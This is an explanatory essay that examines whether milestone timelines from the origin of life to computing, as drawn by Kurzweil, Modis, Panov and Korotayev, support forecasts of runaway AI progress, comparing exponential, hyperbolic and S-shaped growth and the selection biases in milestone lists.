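# Does the History of Evolution, Tools and Computing Predict Runaway AI Progress?

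## What is the argument, and how do exponential and hyperbolic growth differ?

The argument from accelerating history is a way of forecasting the pace of artificial intelligence (AI) from the whole past of life and technology. Life on Earth took billions of years to produce brains. People took far less time to produce computers, and computers took only decades to arrive at large language models, the AI systems trained on text that run today's chatbots. People who accept the argument expect the next steps to come faster still, perhaps without limit. Written out, it has three premises:

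1. The gaps between major steps in the growth of intelligence have shrunk.
2. The shrinking follows a regular law.
3. The law will go on holding.

If all three premises are true, the next major steps will come at shorter intervals than the last ones did. The disagreements are therefore about the premises, and one can be false even if the others are true. Gaps can shrink for unrelated reasons, without any general law causing it, and a law that held for four billion years can stop holding within a decade.

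### An early version and two recent ones

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the best-known early statement of the argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argues that evolution works by positive feedback, in which each stage uses methods produced by the one before and so takes less time. The first cells took billions of years to develop. Major changes took tens of millions of years during the Cambrian explosion, a burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago. Humanlike species developed over millions of years, and *Homo sapiens* over hundreds of thousands. After that, in his account, the major changes came from technology rather than DNA. Sharp edges, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, a major shift around the year 1000 took a century or two, and by 2001 such shifts took a few years.

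Kurzweil also estimated that the rate of technical progress was doubling about every ten years, so the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. The arithmetic is roughly right, since a rate that doubles smoothly every decade adds up to about 15,000 years of progress over a century. But years of progress, unlike transistors on a chip, can't be counted in any agreed way.

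*The Agentification of Scientific Research* (2026), a physicist's view of AI in science, extends this history to language models. It describes three major transformations of information processing: life, human language and the current AI revolution. With language, the most important changes moved from DNA into culture. Large language models now have a breadth of competence comparable to a person's in many domains, and people and AI together may speed up civilization on a still shorter timescale. However, three events have only two intervals between them, which give a single ratio that almost any growth law would fit.

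In *The Dawn of Magic*, the writer Tomas Pueyo (2026) gives more data points, following the economist Robin Hanson. The length of DNA strands doubled every 400 million years, brain size every 35 million, the number of hominids every 250,000, the number of farmers about every 1,000, the industrial economy about every 20, and computing on transistors every two. The doubling time falls at every step, but by irregular amounts, with a factor of about 11 from DNA to brains, then 140, 250, 50 and 10. The quantity that doubles also keeps changing, and a regular law would have to hold across all of those changes.

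### Five kinds of growth

Much of the dispute is over what kind of growth the record shows, and the kinds are easy to confuse. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil compares the growth of brains, roughly one cubic inch every 100,000 years, with that of digital computing, whose performance per dollar doubles about every sixteen months. The rate he gives for brains is linear, while the rate for computing is exponential.

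Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so every doubling takes the same time; money at a fixed rate of interest grows this way. In doubly exponential growth, the percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil claimed that technology grows this way because of a second feedback loop, in which a cheaper technology attracts more resources. Hyperbolic growth has the form constant / (end date minus present date). As the present nears the end date, called the curve's singularity, the denominator shrinks to zero and the quantity goes to infinity. S-shaped growth starts out nearly exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling.

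Doubly exponential and hyperbolic growth are both superexponential, meaning that the percentage rate keeps rising and the doublings get shorter. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the equation that economists commonly use to cover slow and fast growth together:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the quantity, dA/dt is how fast it grows, k is a positive constant, and the exponent r measures how strongly A's current size feeds back into its growth.

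- **r below 1.** Growth is slower than exponential, and each doubling takes longer than the last. At r = 0 growth is linear; at r = 1/2 it goes with the square of time.
- **r equal to 1.** The speed is proportional to the size, and growth is exponential at the rate k.
- **r above 1.** Doubling A more than doubles the speed, and A reaches infinity at a finite date. At r = 2 the solution is exactly the hyperbolic fraction above. Other values above 1 raise that fraction to some power, and Ord calls those curves hyperbolic too.

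When r is above 1, growth reaches infinity at a finite date because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time that the previous one took. For r = 2 the fraction is a half, so if the first doubling takes ten years, the next takes five, the one after that two and a half, and so on. These times add up to twenty years, so infinitely many doublings fit inside that period. Much weaker feedback also produces a singularity, but later. With r = 1.1, each doubling is only about 7% shorter than the last, yet if the first takes ten years, the singularity is about 150 years away.

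"Accelerating history" can describe two different patterns in the gaps between historical milestones. If each gap is half as long as the one before it, the same sum applies, and the milestones converge on a finite end date. If the gaps instead halve every ten calendar years, as they do in Kurzweil's 2001 estimate, milestones arrive exponentially faster but there is no end date.

Doubly exponential growth needs a different equation, because no value of r produces it. Ord offers dA/dt = A log(A). Each doubling takes less time than the one before, but the times shrink too slowly to have a finite total. The hundredth doubling takes very roughly a hundredth as long as the first, and the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. So a rising percentage rate does not by itself imply a singularity. In another of Ord's examples, a quantity grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the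 one after. If that pattern continued, growth would be superexponential, but the quantity would never reach infinity.

For the S-curve, Ord subtracts a braking term from the exponential equation: dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling. The percentage growth rate is then k(1 − A/K). When the quantity reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its growth rate is still 90% of what it would be with no ceiling, so the curve up to that point looks nearly exponential.

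### How the curves look on a chart

Charts of long-run growth usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent multiplication by the same factor, so the distance from 1 to 10 equals the distance from 10 to 100. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on these charts. Kurzweil's plot of twentieth-century computers curved upward instead, so he called the growth doubly exponential.

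Charts that reach back to the origin of life often make the horizontal axis logarithmic as well, because four billion years and the last fifty would not otherwise fit legibly on one page. Such an axis must count years back from a fixed date. If that is the date when a hyperbola becomes infinite, the hyperbola appears as a straight line, because cutting the remaining years to a tenth multiplies the quantity by ten. Any curve that stays finite at the fixed date flattens out as it nears that date, because each step along the axis covers less time than the one before.

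| Growth | Successive doublings | Logarithmic vertical axis only | Both axes logarithmic, against years left before a fixed date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Take longer and longer | Rises, then flattens | Flattens toward the date |
| Exponential | All take the same time | Straight line | Flattens toward the date |
| Doubly exponential | Get shorter, with no finite total | Curves upward without end | Flattens toward the date |
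| Hyperbolic | Each takes a fixed fraction of the last | Curves upward to a vertical wall | Straight line, if the date is the end date |
| S-shaped | Take about the same time, then cease | Straight line, then level | Flattens toward the date |

Whoever draws the chart chooses the fixed date. Moving that date bends a line that was straight, especially at the recent end.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and follows 20/(20 − t), with t in years. This is the equation above with r = 2 and k = 1/20. Compare it with a quantity that also starts at 1 but grows exponentially, doubling every ten years.

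| Year | Hyperbola | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 17.5 | 8 | 3.4 |
| 18.75 | 16 | 3.7 |
| 20 | infinite | 4 |

The two curves stay close for the first ten years. The exponential runs slightly ahead, by about 6% at most, until they meet at year 10. The hyperbola then doubles at years 15, 17.5 and 18.75. By year 18.75 it has reached 16, while the exponential has reached only about 3.7.

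A short record is seldom enough to distinguish the two curves. Someone who measured the quantity for the first decade with errors of 10% could not reliably pick the right one, even though by year 20 the exponential has grown fourfold and the hyperbola has become infinite. Accurate yearly figures would reveal the difference in growth rates, since the hyperbola's rises from 5% to 10% a year over that decade while the exponential's stays near 7%. Estimates of ancient populations or of the brain sizes of extinct species are far less accurate.

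Ord goes further and argues that even exact measurements over a finite stretch cannot settle whether growth will end in a singularity, unless one assumes the form of the equation. The answer depends on how the feedback behaves at sizes nobody has observed yet. Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion.

Whether growth looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard chess rating. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, as Ord points out, so the odds of beating a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially. Taking the logarithm does not remove a singularity, since the logarithm of the hyperbola above also goes to infinity at year 20.

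### What a singularity in a model means

Physicists often treat a singularity in a model as a sign that the model must break down there and some effect it leaves out must take over. Ord recommends the same reading here, and doubts that anyone in the field expects a truly infinite value. In the worked example, the formula must stop describing anything real by year 20 at the latest, though it may be accurate until shortly before then. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, adds that in finite natural systems friction typically slows growth long before the singularity, which turns the hyperbola into an S-curve.

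Ord points out that an infinite value on one measure need not mean infinite ability. For example, engineers measure reliability by the mean time between failures, which goes to infinity if a machine stops failing at its task.

In public discussion, "singularity" rarely has this mathematical sense of a date at which a fitted curve diverges. Kurzweil, who expects "the Singularity" around 2045, wrote in 2001 that growth rates would remain finite, and in the 2024 book he calls the term a metaphor for a change too radical for present minds to understand. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has spoken of standing in its foothills, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Such remarks express a judgement about how momentous the period is.

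### One curve for all of history, or one recent trend

A forecaster can extend the past in two ways. One is to fit a single curve to everything from the first cells to language models and use it to predict the next step. The other, trend extrapolation, is to take one quantity with a clear unit and extend its recent measured growth.

Genewein and colleagues work in the second way. Better hardware has increased computing per dollar about 1.5-fold each year, spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and more efficient algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year. They multiply these gains to get 11.25 and round down to a tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Another decade at that pace would multiply effective compute by ten billion. A sceptic can test each number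 separately, or drop one. If spending stopped growing, the other two trends would still make a fixed AI task at least four times cheaper to run every year, or about a million times cheaper in a decade.

Such a forecast holds only as long as its underlying trends do, and a decade of data is weak evidence about the decade after next. Effective compute is also an input, and Genewein and colleagues think that steady exponential growth in it could produce linear growth in what AI systems can do, exponential growth, or anything in between. A tenfold yearly increase never produces a singularity, however long it continues.

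The long curve has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Its defenders hold that the law outlives any single mechanism. Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and some new method to continue the exponential growth, much as transistors had replaced vacuum tubes. If such replacements follow a law, a forecaster can predict growth beyond the end of one technology's trend, which extending that trend alone does not allow. But the evidence then consists of different kinds of things on one chart, and the forecast depends on the belief that one law joins them. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a study of long-range technology forecasts, notes that Kurzweil has called the Singularity our "destiny". A fitted curve cannot support so strong a claim, because it only summarizes the points already on the chart. Extending it requires a separate reason to think that whatever produced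 those points is still at work.

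## What do timelines from the origin of life to the computer show?

The best-known attempt to draw the whole past as one curve is Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity", from his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). It plots a milestone list, a dated list of events that someone has judged to be major steps in the history of life, people and technology. Each event is a dot whose horizontal position is the number of years since the event and whose height is the number of years from that event to the next one on the list. For example, if the Industrial Revolution came 225 years ago and the next event, modern physics, came 100 years ago, the dot for the Industrial Revolution is at 225 years on the horizontal axis and 125 years on the vertical axis.

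The dots fall close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. On linear axes, the same dots crowd into a corner, and Kurzweil (2006) said in a talk that "it looks like everything just happened". *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, on the book's website, lists the sources for the dates. Most are journal articles, on subjects from traces of early life in Greenland rock to the evolution of human speech.

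Some people accused Kurzweil of plotting only the events that fit the line. He answered by plotting other people's lists too, fourteen by his count in the talk, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar" and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The dots scattered more, but they still followed a line. (Whether selection explains the line anyway is a dispute of its own.)

### Two lists of milestones

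Kurzweil took those lists from Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster who has become one of his sharpest critics. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) describes how he pooled 302 events from the various timelines and sorted them into time bins that widen toward the past. The events formed clusters, and he turned each cluster into one "canonical milestone", dated at roughly the average of its events. This gave him 28 milestones, from the big bang to a final one in 1995 that combines the internet with the sequencing of the human genome. Averaging can make the dates wrong. The milestone that includes the extinction of the dinosaurs is dated 55 million years ago, about 11 million years too late.

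Modis acknowledges weaknesses in the data. Only Sagan's calendar gave dates for the whole span. The Nobel laureate Paul Boyer supplied a complete list without dates, another list consisted of Modis's own guesses, and one source was a biology professor's class assignment posted online. In *The Singularity Myth*, a review of Kurzweil's book, Modis (2006) adds that Kurzweil counted the average of thirteen of the lists as another list and then claimed fifteen independent sources.

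The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a separate series of twenty "biospheric revolutions" at about the same time. It begins with the origin of life 4 billion years ago and the rise of atmospheric oxygen 1.5 billion years ago. Later entries include the first cities, the empires and philosophies of the first millennium BC, steam and electricity in the 1830s, the information revolution of 1950 and the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991.

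The Moscow scholar Andrey Korotayev compared the two series before analysing them in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018). He reports that Modis and Panov did not know of each other's work and that their original source lists did not overlap. Modis used works in English, while eighteen of Panov's thirty references were by Russian scientists. Their milestones also differ. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten and Panov lists seven, and few of them match. Only the origin of life has about the same name and date in both series.

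### From gaps to a formula

For his reanalysis Korotayev used Modis's milestones, which Kurzweil had also printed as a chart, because Modis had published every date. Like Kurzweil he left out the big bang, so 27 milestones and 26 gaps remained. He then proceeded as follows:

1. He turned each gap into a rate by dividing one by the gap, as Panov had done before him. The 125 years between the Industrial Revolution and modern physics become 1/125, or 0.8 milestones per century.
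2. He replaced "years before the present" with "years left before an end date", and left the end date open.
3. He fitted a curve of the form rate = C / (years left)^β, and looked for the end date that brought the curve closest to the points.

The best end date was 2029. The constant C came out at 2.054 and the exponent β at 1.003, which is so close to 1 that Korotayev dropped it:

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

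Here t is the calendar year and the rate is in milestones per year. The fitted curve accounted for 99.89% of the variation in the data (R² = 0.9989).

This is a hyperbola. With 2 billion years left, the formula gives about one milestone per billion years. With 2,000 years left, it gives one per thousand years, and with 200 years left, in 1829, one per century. Each gap takes up a little less than half of the time remaining, so each is about half as long as the one before. In Ord's equation, the rate of milestones grows with r = 2, so when the rate doubles, the speed at which it rises quadruples.

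The following table compares some of Modis's gaps with those that the formula gives.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Actual gap to the next (years) | Gap from the formula (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life on Earth | 4 billion | 2 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Cambrian explosion, first land plants | 430 million | 220 million | 209 million |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 1.1 million |
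| *Homo sapiens* | 555,000 | 230,000 | 270,000 |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,100 | 5,400 |
| Renaissance, printing press | 539 | 314 | 277 |
| Industrial Revolution | 225 | 125 | 124 |
| Modern physics, electricity | 100 | 50 | 63 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 38 |

The agreement is good, but less impressive than an R² of 0.999 suggests. The gap after the first stone tools is about 50% longer than the formula predicts, and such misses barely lower R² because the rates span a factor of more than 100 million. The two axes are also linked, because the gap after an event is part of the time left. An event a century ago can't have a gap of a million years, whatever pattern history follows. Modis criticized Kurzweil's charts on related grounds in his 2006 review, arguing that a line can correlate perfectly with data and still have the wrong slope.

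Panov's series gave almost the same result. The best-fitting curve was 1.886 / (years left)^1.01, with an end date of 2027 and an R² of 0.9991. Korotayev had serious doubts about the choice of milestones and the dates in both lists, and writes that he began to take the lists seriously only when the two equations matched. Both equations also have the same form as one that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted to world population in 1960. The match is evidence that the curve does not come from one man's choice of sources, but it is weaker evidence about history itself, since two compilers can share a sense of what counts as a major event.

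The end dates are less reliable than the shape. Moving the end date from 2029 to 2049 changes the time between the invention of agriculture and the end date by 0.2%, and the time from the Industrial Revolution by 8%. Only the last few dots constrain the date, and a different method can shift it by decades. Panov had calculated an end date of 2004 from the same list by assuming that each phase of history was shorter than the last by a constant factor, which he estimated at 2.67. Sergey Grinchenko did a similar calculation on a series of his own in 2001 and got 1981. The historian Henry Adams had tried something similar in 1909 and got either 1921 or 2025, depending on the version.

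### Why Korotayev says that Kurzweil misnamed the curve

Kurzweil calls the acceleration exponential. Korotayev fitted an exponential and a hyperbola to the same 26 rates, and the exponential fit them badly. Kurzweil's own chart already suggested a hyperbola, because it shows a straight line on two logarithmic axes. Korotayev finds it strange that Kurzweil overlooked this. A few pages after the chart, Kurzweil explains what a mathematical singularity is and illustrates it with a graph of one divided by x, whose equation is nearly the same as that of the curve that fits the milestones.

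A rough calculation supports Korotayev. Suppose the gap between milestones was five years in 2000, and the rate of milestones had always doubled every decade, as Kurzweil estimated for recent times. Two thousand years contain 200 doublings, so the gap around the year 1 would have been 2^200 times longer, far more than the age of the universe. Kurzweil avoids this result because he holds that the acceleration has itself sped up. But if the doubling time shrinks in proportion to the time left before some date, the curve is a hyperbola.

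The label matters for the forecast because only the hyperbola has an end date. Kurzweil therefore did not read his 2045 date for the "Singularity" off this chart. He based it mainly on his projections of computing power.

### Drum's objection

The blogger Kevin Drum noticed the problem with the end date when the book came out in 2005. He agreed with Kurzweil's main argument about machine intelligence, but in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* he complained that the chart "cheats" by stopping about thirty years before the present. When he extended the line to the previous month, it put major inventions about a week apart. If the chart was right, the singularity should have been imminent in 2005 instead of forty years away.

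His result follows from how Kurzweil drew the axes. The horizontal axis counts years back from the present, and along the line the time from each event to the next is about half the time from that event to the present. So an event two weeks ago should have been followed by another one week ago. The same would be true of a chart drawn in 1905, because a straight line on such axes always runs toward the date from which the years are counted.

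Kurzweil replied by email that it "isn't valid to extend a log-log plot". Such a plot shows only that change accelerated in the past, and its time axis cannot extend into the future. A forecaster should instead plot the trend against calendar time with a logarithmic vertical axis, and extend it only after checking that the process will not level off. Kurzweil said he had made this check for computing by considering its physical limits. For the pace of change itself, he pointed to how long new communication technologies took to reach mass use. In his 2006 talk, he said that the telephone took about half a century to reach a quarter of the US population, and the web about seven years.

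He is right about the axis, but a plot that only records past acceleration cannot support a forecast, which is most of what the chart seemed to offer. Adoption times are also a different quantity from the gaps between milestones, and they cover little more than a century. Korotayev's method removes the technical obstacle by counting the years to an end date estimated from the data. The line can then extend past the present, and it reaches infinity in 2029.

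### What happens at the end date

Kurzweil and his critics disagree about whether the years around 2029 will bring much faster change or the start of a slowdown.

Kurzweil expects faster change. In The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book, he forecasts that technology will grow so steeply before mid-century that the curve will look vertical. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that he has repeatedly predicted AI able to do anything a person can by 2029, and a billionfold increase in human intelligence by 2045. Korotayev's fit, which Kurzweil did not make, also has an end date of 2029, but this is a coincidence.

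The psychologist and historian Akop Nazaretyan also treated the hyperbola as a forecast and expected it to turn vertical around the middle of the century. Korotayev objects that none of the researchers Nazaretyan relied on had calculated such a date. Panov's own calculation gave 2004, and he later turned to studying a slowdown in science and technology.

Korotayev thinks the end date marks an inflection point, after which the pace of change will begin a long decline. His main argument is an analogy with world population, which followed the same kind of curve until the early 1970s, decades before that curve's end date. He thinks the milestones have probably left their curve too, and he cites work on slowing economic and technical growth. His reading is reasonable, since the formula has to fail by 2029 at the latest. But he also reports that the hyperbola fits the milestones closely up to the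 last points, so the case for a slowdown has to come from other data.

*Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) finds that the development of the universe slowed for a few billion years after the big bang, so not every long record shows acceleration.

### Modis's forecasts and the years since 2000

Modis also expects a slowdown, but unlike Korotayev, he derives it from the milestones. He defines a milestone's importance as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all canonical milestones are equally important, the change each one introduces is proportional to one divided by that time, which is the same quantity as Korotayev's rate.

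Modis plots this quantity against the milestone's number in the sequence instead of the calendar year, which is why he calls the runaway curve exponential while Korotayev calls it hyperbolic. If every gap is half the last one, the change per milestone doubles with each milestone, which is exponential growth on Modis's axis. In calendar time, the same milestones get closer together and converge on a finite date, which is hyperbolic growth. In the 2012 chapter, he calculates that this curve would bring a new milestone every six days by 2022 and infinite change within another year.

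Modis prefers a bell-shaped curve, which rises almost exponentially and then falls, as the growth rate of an S-curve does. Both curves fitted his data about equally well, and he admits that the bell's slightly better fit is a weak argument for it. But their forecasts differ greatly, so later events could show which curve is better. The table adds the dates that Korotayev's formula gives, starting from 1995 and using each gap to date the next milestone.

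| Milestone after 1995 | Modis, exponential | Korotayev's formula, extended | Modis, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2012 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2020 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2024 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2027 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2028 | 2515 |

In 2012 Modis saw no obvious candidate for a new milestone. He argued that this absence was significant because people had recognised the importance of the internet as it spread and of nuclear energy before it existed. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024), which grew out of a 2021 talk, concludes that the exponential reading had failed because it required five milestones by then and Modis had observed none. Another of his updates, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, suggested that the milestone due around 2033 might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics,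 nanotechnology and bioengineering.

Modis (2025) then changed the count in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, accepting the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet or the printing press. This was ten years earlier than his bell curve predicted and fourteen years later than the first date on the exponential schedule, which called for five milestones by then and was about to end. On Modis's count, neither forecast was accurate. A defender of the exponential schedule could add the smartphone or gene editing, but would need a rule for including them that also applies to earlier centuries.

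For the 2025 paper, Modis built a new list restricted to human history. He pooled 128 events from four main sources, including a set of 25 that ChatGPT supplied and he checked and edited, and derived fourteen milestones from them. Some dates changed considerably. The domestication of fire, for example, moved from 325,000 years ago to 700,000. The new bell curve peaks at about the present and puts the next milestones around 2050, 2090 and 2150. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, repeats the forecast and guesses that the 2050 milestone will combine bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. He explains the decline by analogy with cream stirred into coffee, which is simple to describe before and after mixing but complicated in between. He grants that the mathematical relationship behind the analogy does not hold for every system.

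The decline also follows from Modis's choice of curve, since a bell curve must fall after its peak. He reports that every milestone before the Renaissance fits a purely exponential trend, so the case for a peak depends on the last half-dozen milestones. In his 2026 table, the gaps since the Renaissance are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. None is longer than the one before it, so the gaps lengthen only in his forecast. There is some sign, though, that they are shrinking more slowly. Over the full list, a gap is on average about 45% as long as the previous one, but the last two were 100% and 61%. If the gaps returned to the old average, the next milestone would arrive around 2036, about fifteen years before Modis expects it.

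## Does the acceleration come from history or from how the milestones are chosen?

The way a list maker chooses milestones can produce a hyperbola even if history did not accelerate. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), a post on the blog Deep Freeze 9, explains how. Suppose someone draws a timeline from the first cells to the internet on a logarithmic scale, with marks at 10, 100 and 1,000 years ago and so on. If they spread events evenly along that scale, as many will fall between 10 and 100 years ago as between 100 million and a billion years ago, so the gaps between events will shrink toward the present.

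The post also suggests that people choose events this way because interest in the past fades with distance. Someone living in 1600 could have named as many major events from the previous century as a person today can name from the twentieth. A modern list maker reduces the sixteenth century to the Reformation but lists radio, powered flight, nuclear weapons and transistors separately.

### How even spacing produces the curve

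Suppose each event on a list is q times as old as the next one. If an event happened t years ago, the next happened t/q years ago, so:

gap = t − t/q = t(1 − 1/q)

The rate of milestones is one divided by the gap:

rate = q/(q − 1) × 1/t

Since q is constant throughout the list, every gap is the same fraction of the event's age. The rate is therefore a hyperbola that goes to infinity at t = 0, the present.

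For example, if events happened 1,024, 512, 256 and 128 years ago, the gap after the first is 512 years, so the rate is 1/512 per year, or 2/1,024. The gap after the second is 256 years, so the rate is 1/256, or 2/512. The rate is exactly 2/t for the whole list, where t is how many years ago the event happened.

Korotayev found a rate of 2.054/x for Modis's milestones. A perfectly even list gives that constant if q is about 1.95. The comparison is fair because Korotayev, too, assigns each rate to the earlier of the two events. (Assigning it to the later one would turn 2/t into 1/t.)

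But t counts years before the list maker's present, while Korotayev's x counts years before 2029. The difference matters only for recent events. A perfectly even list would put the end date at about 2000, the year from which Modis counted. Korotayev's later date comes mainly from the last gap in the lists. Modis has nothing between the cluster around 1950 and the internet milestone of 1995, though even spacing would put an event in the mid-1970s. Panov's list has a similar gap between 1950 and 1991. History may have been on a course that would end in the late 2020s, or list makers may hesitate to call something a milestone until a few decades have passed.

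In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber lists milestones whose distance from 2040 halves at each step. Using a lifetime of 80 years, he finds major events 512, 256, 128 lifetimes and so on before 2040, with errors of not much more than 10%. The list begins with the spread of modern humans from Africa, followed by the bow and arrow, agriculture and writing. This match is easier to achieve than it looks, because one entry can include many events. The entry for about 1400 combines the Mongol Empire, guns, the Renaissance, European printing, the Reformation and the start of the Scientific Revolution, which together span roughly three centuries.

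Schmidhuber advises readers to be skeptical of his own list. He was born in 1963 and would like to see history converge in his lifetime, so he may be noticing the patterns that suit him. He suggests that such lists might only reflect how people and societies store memories. If each stretch of the past gets the same amount of space in memory, and each stretch is twice as long as the one after it, history will seem to accelerate.

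### Where even spacing could have entered the data

Modis reports that he sorted his events into logarithmic time bins, chosen so that each caught one cluster. Taking one milestone from each bin produces dates that are close to evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. He says the bins were not arbitrary, because the need for them became obvious when he plotted the events on several ordinary graphs. That is a reasonable way to find clusters, but it means the regularity of the dates comes partly from the bins.

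Modis noticed the same problem in Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into one year. In parts of the calendar, Sagan seemed to report something for every month or every second, "as if he is driven by the structure of the time buckets". Of the twelve lists Modis gathered from others, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, so Modis added a list of his own, partly to cover that period better. The recent milestones, which largely determine the end date, therefore depend on a list distorted by its calendar format and on Modis's own choices.

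### Why the fit looks so good

Korotayev's R² of 0.9989 is calculated from the logarithms of rates that span eight powers of ten, so even large errors barely lower it. The Deep Freeze 9 post reports an R² of only 0.7 for a straight line fitted to Modis's data on ordinary axes, where the few oldest events dominate the fit.

The gap between an event and the next one is part of the event's age, and that alone nearly guarantees that plotting gaps against ages will give something like a line. Suppose each event is between 1.11 and 10 times as old as the next. Every gap is then between 10% and 90% of the event's age. On logarithmic axes, the dots fall in a band less than one power of ten wide and at least eight powers of ten long, which looks like a line.

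If 27 dates were scattered at random on a logarithmic scale over the same span, the R² would average about 0.97, so most of the apparent success comes from the scale. The real milestones are more regularly spaced than random ones. A law of history could explain that, but so could Modis's bins or a list maker's wish to cover every period.

### Would the singularity have looked near in 1800?

If the acceleration comes from how people choose milestones, the curve's end date should depend on when the list was made. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, claims that it does. He starts from Drum's extended version of Kurzweil's chart, which put the singularity at the time the chart was drawn. Kelly argues that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same chart in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800, and that the same would have been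 true when the first cities appeared or when radio was invented. He concludes that the singularity is a phantom that appears whenever someone looks back on exponential acceleration.

He mistakenly writes that exponential growth makes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, when in fact hyperbolic growth does. The error affects his conclusion, because a hyperbola, unlike an exponential, has an end date built into its formula. If history had followed Korotayev's formula, a careful fit made in 1800 should have given an end date near 2029.

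Kelly's claim about Franklin holds only if the list changes with its maker. If we keep only Modis's milestones up to 1800 and measure their ages from that year, the milestone that includes the fall of Rome is 1,240 years old. The gap between it and the next milestone is 901 years, or 73% of its age. For the Renaissance, the gap is 93% of its age. On the full chart, the gap is usually about half the milestone's age, so the recent dots on Franklin's chart would bend away from the line. To keep the line straight, Franklin would have needed extra milestones from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries that modern lists leave out. He could probably have found some easily.

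Schmidhuber gives an example of how this could happen. He imagines a historian in 1525 who is impressed by European printing (around 1444), the voyage to America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the intervals keep halving, the milestones converge on 1540.

None of this rules out an abrupt change. In a later online exchange with a reader, Kelly agreed that one could come "any day now", long before any singularity on a curve. He criticizes using the chart to predict when it will come.

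### Can anyone draw such a curve?

In *Postscript Re* (2001), written before Kurzweil's book came out, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit the curves he wanted. He argued that a pessimist could list Sputnik, the Apollo programme, the space shuttle and the failed Mars missions of the time, and conclude that space exploration was winding down. Lanier considered that extrapolation meaningless, but no worse in principle than Kurzweil's.

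Lanier also lists moral advances that come faster and faster. The list starts with 1776, the American Civil War and women's suffrage, and continues with the civil rights, antiwar, women's, gay rights and animal rights movements. On a graph, moral progress seems to head for a singularity in about 1969. Lanier was nine that year and remembers the mood of accelerating social change, and how depressed people were when the transformation did not come. More than half of the items on the list come from the postwar decades, as one would expect if the even-spacing explanation is right.

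### The reply from independent lists

Lanier suspected Kurzweil of choosing convenient milestones. Kurzweil (2005) gives a good answer in *The Singularity Is Near*, where he writes that the straight line "does not depend on my particular selection of events". Other people's lists give much the same line. Korotayev gives a stronger version of this reply, because the curves for Modis's and Panov's separate lists have nearly the same constant, exponent and end date.

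The agreement is unimpressive because those three numbers could not easily have differed. Any list spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale gives an exponent of 1. The end date falls near the time of writing, and both men were writing shortly after 2000. The constant depends only on the spacing, which is set by how many milestones the list maker fits into the span. The table shows the constant for evenly spaced lists that run from 4 billion to 50 years ago.

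| Number of gaps | Age of each event divided by age of the next | Constant in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| 18 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 24 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 40 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

Panov's list has 18 gaps in this span and Modis's has 24, so even spacing predicts constants of about 1.6 and 1.9. Korotayev found 1.886 and 2.054, both slightly higher, as expected when the spacing is a little uneven. Two people working independently would get similar constants if each chose to list twenty or thirty milestones.

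Schmidhuber objects that Kurzweil's historians are all contemporaries and may share a bias. They count back from nearly the same present, and they know the twentieth century far better than the twelfth. Adding more lists would not remove a shared bias, because averaging removes only errors that differ between list makers.

Modis raised a similar doubt about his own work. In his 2012 chapter, over the editor's vehement objections, he wrote that fading memory would be enough to explain his pattern. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list, and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would know what Facebook, or even the internet, had been. (By 2026 his list had "social media" on it, as part of the AI milestone.)

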